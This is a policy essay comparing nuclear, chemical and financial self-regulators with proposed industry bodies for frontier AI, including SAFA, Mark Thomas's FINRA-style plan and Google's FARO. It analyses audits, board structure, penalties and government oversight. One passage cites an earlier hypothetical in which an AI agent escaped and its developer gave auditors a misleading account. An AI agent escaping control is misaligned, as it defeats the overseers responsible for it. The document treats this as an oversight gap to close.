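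INPO sends a team of about 20 people to each plant roughly every two years. The team includes engineers and operators from other utilities, who watch the staff at work for about two weeks and compare what they see with INPO's standards. INPO then discusses the findings with the plant's managers and gives the plant a grade from 1, the best, to 5.

INPO does not publish the grades, but Rees describes how its president showed them once a year to the assembled chief executives of the utilities. Those with the best plants were congratulated, and those with the worst were embarrassed in front of people whose respect they wanted. Secrecy made plant operators more willing to admit mistakes, but it also kept people living nearby from knowing which plants INPO considered weak.

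Insurance gives nuclear utilities a financial reason to belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and earn good grades from it. Federal rules require an operator to carry more than $1 billion of insurance to stabilise and clean up a reactor after an accident. The utilities' mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, covers only INPO members and considers INPO's grades when it sets premiums. A utility that left INPO would therefore have trouble keeping its reactors running, although no law requires it to be a member.

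### Peach Bottom

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania received poor INPO evaluations for years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did little about them. On 31 March 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had recognised the bad management much earlier but had not been able to change it.

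INPO had more influence once the plant was closed. Early in 1988 its president, Zack Pate, sent the company a severe criticism of its senior management and recovery plans. The company's chairman and president both left soon afterwards, and the reactors did not restart until 1989. Rees concluded that INPO depended on the NRC, because a utility that ignored its peers risked much harsher treatment from the government.

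A joint body for AI could have the same problem INPO had before the shutdown. Its experts might know for years that developer A's safeguards were poor, while A's managers put up with one embarrassing meeting a year. The body could reduce this risk by setting a deadline after which it must report an uncorrected fault to A's board, and a later deadline after which it must tell a regulator.

### Later judgments of INPO

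American reactors produced about 56 per cent of their maximum possible output in 1980 and about 90 per cent by the early 2000s. Emergency shutdowns also became much rarer. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) deserves some of the credit, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its rules over the same period and operators gained experience. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that selling many reactors to companies in competitive electricity markets, and consolidating them under fewer owners, had raised output by about 10 per cent. Since every American operator belonged to INPO, researchers cannot compare members with non-members.

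INPO's evaluations also missed a serious fault at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, as did NRC inspectors. In 2002 workers there found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure.

After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a presidential commission recommended in 2011 that oil companies set up a safety institute modelled on INPO. It warned of two difficulties, both relevant to AI. Oil companies compete and guard their technology, whereas most utilities in INPO's early years had regional monopolies and could share their mistakes without losing customers. The commission also wanted the institute to be separate from the industry's lobby group, the American Petroleum Institute, but the industry placed its new safety centre inside that group.

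AI developers are more like the oil companies, because they compete for customers. If INPO's president showed other utilities that a plant had a grade of 4, they could not take its customers. If the head of a joint AI body showed a developer's rivals that it had the same grade, their sales staff could use it against that developer the next day. The body could show each chief executive only that company's own grade and the average, but this would remove much of the embarrassment.

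### Responsible Care without penalties

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies started the Responsible Care programme the next year, and the American trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in 1988. The association required every member to commit to principles and to codes on subjects such as preventing pollution and handling chemicals safely. Members graded their own progress, and the association kept the individual results confidential. In the programme's first decade, it does not appear to have expelled any member for breaking the codes.

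Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using data from 1987 to 1996 on about 3,600 plants belonging to some 1,500 companies. American plants had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government, and King and Lenox weighted each release by the chemical's toxicity. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally release, and rated each plant as dirtier or cleaner than expected. This let them compare a large chemical refinery with a small paint factory.

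King and Lenox found that companies with dirtier plants for their size and sector were more likely to join the programme. They found no evidence that membership sped up improvement, and some evidence that members improved more slowly than non-members. Both groups cut their releases, so a chart of the members' progress alone would have made the programme look successful.

Companies chose whether to join, so members' slower progress may have had other causes, such as older plants that were harder to clean up. In a 2013 study using data up to 2001, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for such differences and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. In a companion study, they found that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants. Companies may have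 worked harder on accidents because explosions make the news and damage the companies' own property, while pollution mostly harms other people. Members of an AI body might likewise do more to prevent an embarrassing break-in than to limit harm that nobody can trace to them.

Responsible Care also seems to have helped its members' reputations. Michael Barnett and Andrew King found in 2008 that an accident at one chemical company lowered the share prices of others, and that this effect weakened after the programme began. A voluntary body can therefore benefit its members even if it does little to change their conduct.

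### The move to outside certification

In the early 2000s the association, by then renamed the American Chemistry Council, began to require a common management system, public reporting and certification by outside auditors. Companies no longer graded themselves, which had been the most obvious weakness. But each company hires its own auditors, and they certify that it has a working system for managing risks, which does not guarantee low emissions.

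There is less evidence on the certified programme, because both 2013 studies use data from before the change and later research has not clearly settled how much certification added. A better test of auditors' incentives is an experiment that Esther Duflo and colleagues ran in the Indian state of Gujarat, with industrial plants that had to hire pollution auditors. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditor, paid a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely than the others to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants they audited went on to pollute less.

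The Gujarat result, published in 2013, is among the best evidence that a joint AI body should choose and pay the auditors itself. Auditors there could check each other with a simple smoke measurement, but two AI auditors may honestly disagree about whether a model is safe, so repeat tests would catch less dishonesty.

### Mark Thomas's supervised self-regulator

Mark Thomas, then a law student at Harvard, proposed in April 2026 that Congress copy FINRA's structure for AI. Every developer above a threshold would have to join a self-regulatory organisation, and a new federal agency would approve its rules and hear appeals. He wanted the agency to recognise the Frontier Model Forum as that organisation, since every major American laboratory except xAI belonged to it. The organisation's rules could require outside audits and minimum testing periods before release.

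In his example, a new model scores above a set level on a test of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer must then run further tests. If the results are inadequate, it must fix the model or keep it off the market. If it releases the model anyway, the organisation can suspend the model and fine the developer. If the organisation does nothing, the agency can go to court.

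By July several companies and officials had taken up the idea. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent regulator, which Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) describes as one with industry input. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, filled in details that were missing from the public proposals, and revised several of his own:

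| | April | July |
|---|---|---|
| Industry seats on the board | One for each member company | Elected by the members, after a transition |
| Independent governors | Some | Two or three more than the industry governors |
| Supervisor | A new agency | A new agency built out of CAISI, inside the Commerce Department |
| Funding | Fees from AI laboratories | A charge on companies that supply computing power |
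| Minor rule changes | Could take effect at once | The supervisor must approve every new rule |

The change to elected seats matters more as membership grows. If 12 companies each held a seat, a board on which independents outnumbered company representatives by two or three would have 26 or 27 members. If the 12 companies instead elected five governors between them, the board would have only 12 or 13.

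Thomas would require a majority of the industry governors and a majority of the sitting independents to approve each new independent governor. This should produce governors whom both sides respect, but it also lets three of the five industry governors reject anyone they consider too strict. If enough seats stayed empty, the independents would lose their majority. The World Trade Organization lost its appeal body through such vacancies, so the rules should keep each independent governor in office until a successor takes over.

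The charge on computing power would reduce the influence each developer gains over the budget by contributing to it. It would also raise money from foreign models that run in American data centres. But Google both supplies computing power and develops models, so it would still have more influence than most members.

Foreign developers would have to obey the rules without a vote. The supervisor would oversee models that anyone can download, because their developers would not be members. This partly addresses the fear that closed-model companies would write rules for their open-model competitors, though the supervisor might still adopt the companies' standards.

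### Google's version

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) proposes a frontier AI regulatory organisation, or FARO. The paper appeared in June, between Thomas's two articles, and links to the first. The FARO would have independent and industry directors, and a federal department such as Commerce, Treasury or Energy would oversee it. Any company that had developed a frontier model would become a member. The threshold for a frontier model would be 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training until experts could replace it with a test of what a model can do.

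FARO's audits would start out much weaker than the examinations in Thomas's plan. Established audit firms would check once a year whether a developer had followed its own published safety framework, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass easily. Auditors would receive a predefined set of documents, the company could present a plan to correct problems before the report became final, and only FARO would receive the report. In the earlier example, developer A could keep auditors from checking its misleading account of the agent's escape, because the standard documents would not include the logs. Google expects audits against common technical standards to follow once those standards exist.

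It is not entirely clear whether the audits would be compulsory. The white paper compares FARO to bodies with binding rules, but Google's president of global affairs called the audits "voluntary" when he announced the paper (Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*). Thomas's plan is stricter on this point. Enforcement staff would examine a model's whole life, from the choice of training data onwards, and even models used only by the developer's own employees would have to pass safety tests.

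Critics also object to the companies' role in setting the agenda. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* argues that Google is helping to decide what counts as an AI problem. FARO would focus on threats to national security and public safety, and Google would leave most everyday harms to existing laws.

### A dozen members instead of 3,000

Thomas expects an AI body to have perhaps a dozen members and argues that this would make supervision easier. A team that can thoroughly examine 12 firms a year could cover all 12 developers annually, but would need 250 years to cover 3,000 brokers. The supervising agency would also have far fewer rule changes to read.

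Thomas's use of Madoff is less convincing. He says a fraudster like Madoff can hide among thousands of brokers, but Madoff was a former chairman of Nasdaq, and the SEC had received detailed complaints about him. Examiners knew where to look and still failed to ask the right questions. A joint body with 12 members would have more time for each, but it would also deal constantly with the same few executives and might come to trust them too much.

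Thomas concedes that a small membership concentrates power, and he relies on independent directors, whistleblower protection and an active supervisor to control it. A small body may also be reluctant to use its heaviest penalty. Barring one of 3,000 brokers hardly affects customers, but barring a leading AI developer could disrupt thousands of businesses and remove a large part of the body's support. If a bar would cost a developer $20 billion, but the developer thinks the body would impose it after only one in a hundred detected breaches, the threat deters no more than a guaranteed fine of $200 million. Suspending a single model is a more credible penalty because customers can switch to an older one.

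Thomas also argues that members will want their rivals examined, since each rule burdens some companies more than others. This is plausible when one developer has broken a rule that the rest have kept. It is less plausible when the whole group gains from the same misconduct, as the Nasdaq dealers did. A dozen developers that all wanted shorter safety tests could agree on them more easily than 3,000 could, and there would be fewer dissenting members to tell outsiders.

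A small membership seems to make it easier to find breaches but harder to punish them and to write strict rules. Government supervision is therefore more important in a body of 12 members than in one of 3,000, even though supervising the smaller body takes less work.

### What SAFA would lack

The companies behind SAFA reportedly took FINRA as their model but plan to start without a government supervisor. They could copy some of FINRA's features in a membership contract.

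| FINRA's feature | Could SAFA have it without the government? |
|---|---|
| More public than industry governors | Yes |
| Fees from every member | Yes, as long as members stay |
| Compulsory membership | No |
| Outside approval of rules | Only from someone the members choose |
| Appeals to a public authority | No, though an arbitrator could hear them |
| Power to bar a firm from the market | No, only to expel it or withdraw a certificate |
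| A regulator that steps in if the body does nothing | No |
| Protection from competition law for supervised rules | No |

The largest loss is that membership would not be compulsory. Meta could stay out, and a member could leave when it faced a penalty. SAFA would be closer to Responsible Care than to FINRA unless insurers or large customers made its certificate a condition of doing business, as the nuclear insurer did for INPO.

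SAFA would have no regulator behind it, which would matter most after a scandal. The SEC could force the NASD to change its board in 1996, but nobody outside SAFA could do the same if its board proved too friendly to the members. Some company representatives still hope for a later link with the government, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*.

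Thomas suggests that, until Congress acts, the president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers, which would protect their cooperation from competition law. The new body would submit test guidelines to CAISI, and federal agencies would buy only from developers that met the approved standards. This could give SAFA outside approval and a real penalty, though a developer with few government contracts could ignore it and a later president could end it.

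### Speed and expertise against independence

Defenders of supervised self-regulation argue that the government cannot write good rules for frontier AI quickly enough. Thomas estimates that a high-quality AI engineer earns about $1 million a year and thinks Congress would never let a civil servant earn that much. A body funded by industry could pay such salaries, and it could update a test within weeks when a new model made the old one useless. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier likewise considers existing government systems unsuited to detecting the risks or judging the laboratories' safeguards, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). Kahn reports that even David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, who usually opposes technology regulation, preferred the idea to direct government regulation.

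Thomas also argues that a self-regulator could be more politically independent than a government agency. After the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, but he could not dismiss the board of a private non-profit. A developer that had quarrelled with the White House might therefore get a fairer hearing from a self-regulator.

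Critics reply that speed and expertise help only if the body wants to be strict. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, accepts a narrow role for self-regulators, but not as a substitute for public oversight. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio understood the practical case for starting with voluntary tests, but told Kahn's readers that there had to be a precise plan for making them mandatory. According to The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*, others fear that strict rules would favour the largest laboratories over start-ups. Thomas answers that frontier models already cost billions of dollars to build, so compliance costs would keep out few serious competitors.

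Thomas accepts that a self-regulator might write only the minimum set of rules. He proposes a supervisor that can demand a rule on a given subject by a deadline and impose its own if the response is inadequate. That supervisor would need to judge whether a rule is good, so the government would need some expertise of its own. CAISI, the agency he would build on, lost its director in July after about three months. The administration had replaced its first choice for the job because he once worked for Anthropic. Classified work would add to the difficulty. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a body testing frontier models would soon produce information that is itself a national security asset, which no FINRA examination has ever done.

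Thomas also admits that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency the same advantages through higher pay, industry fees and faster procedures, but he doubts that it would. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, want Congress to try by creating a new expert agency that would require safety tests and also deal with competition and data protection. Both an agency and a self-regulator would need a statute to work fully. An agency would leave less of the drafting to the companies, while a self-regulator could begin part of its work before Congress voted.
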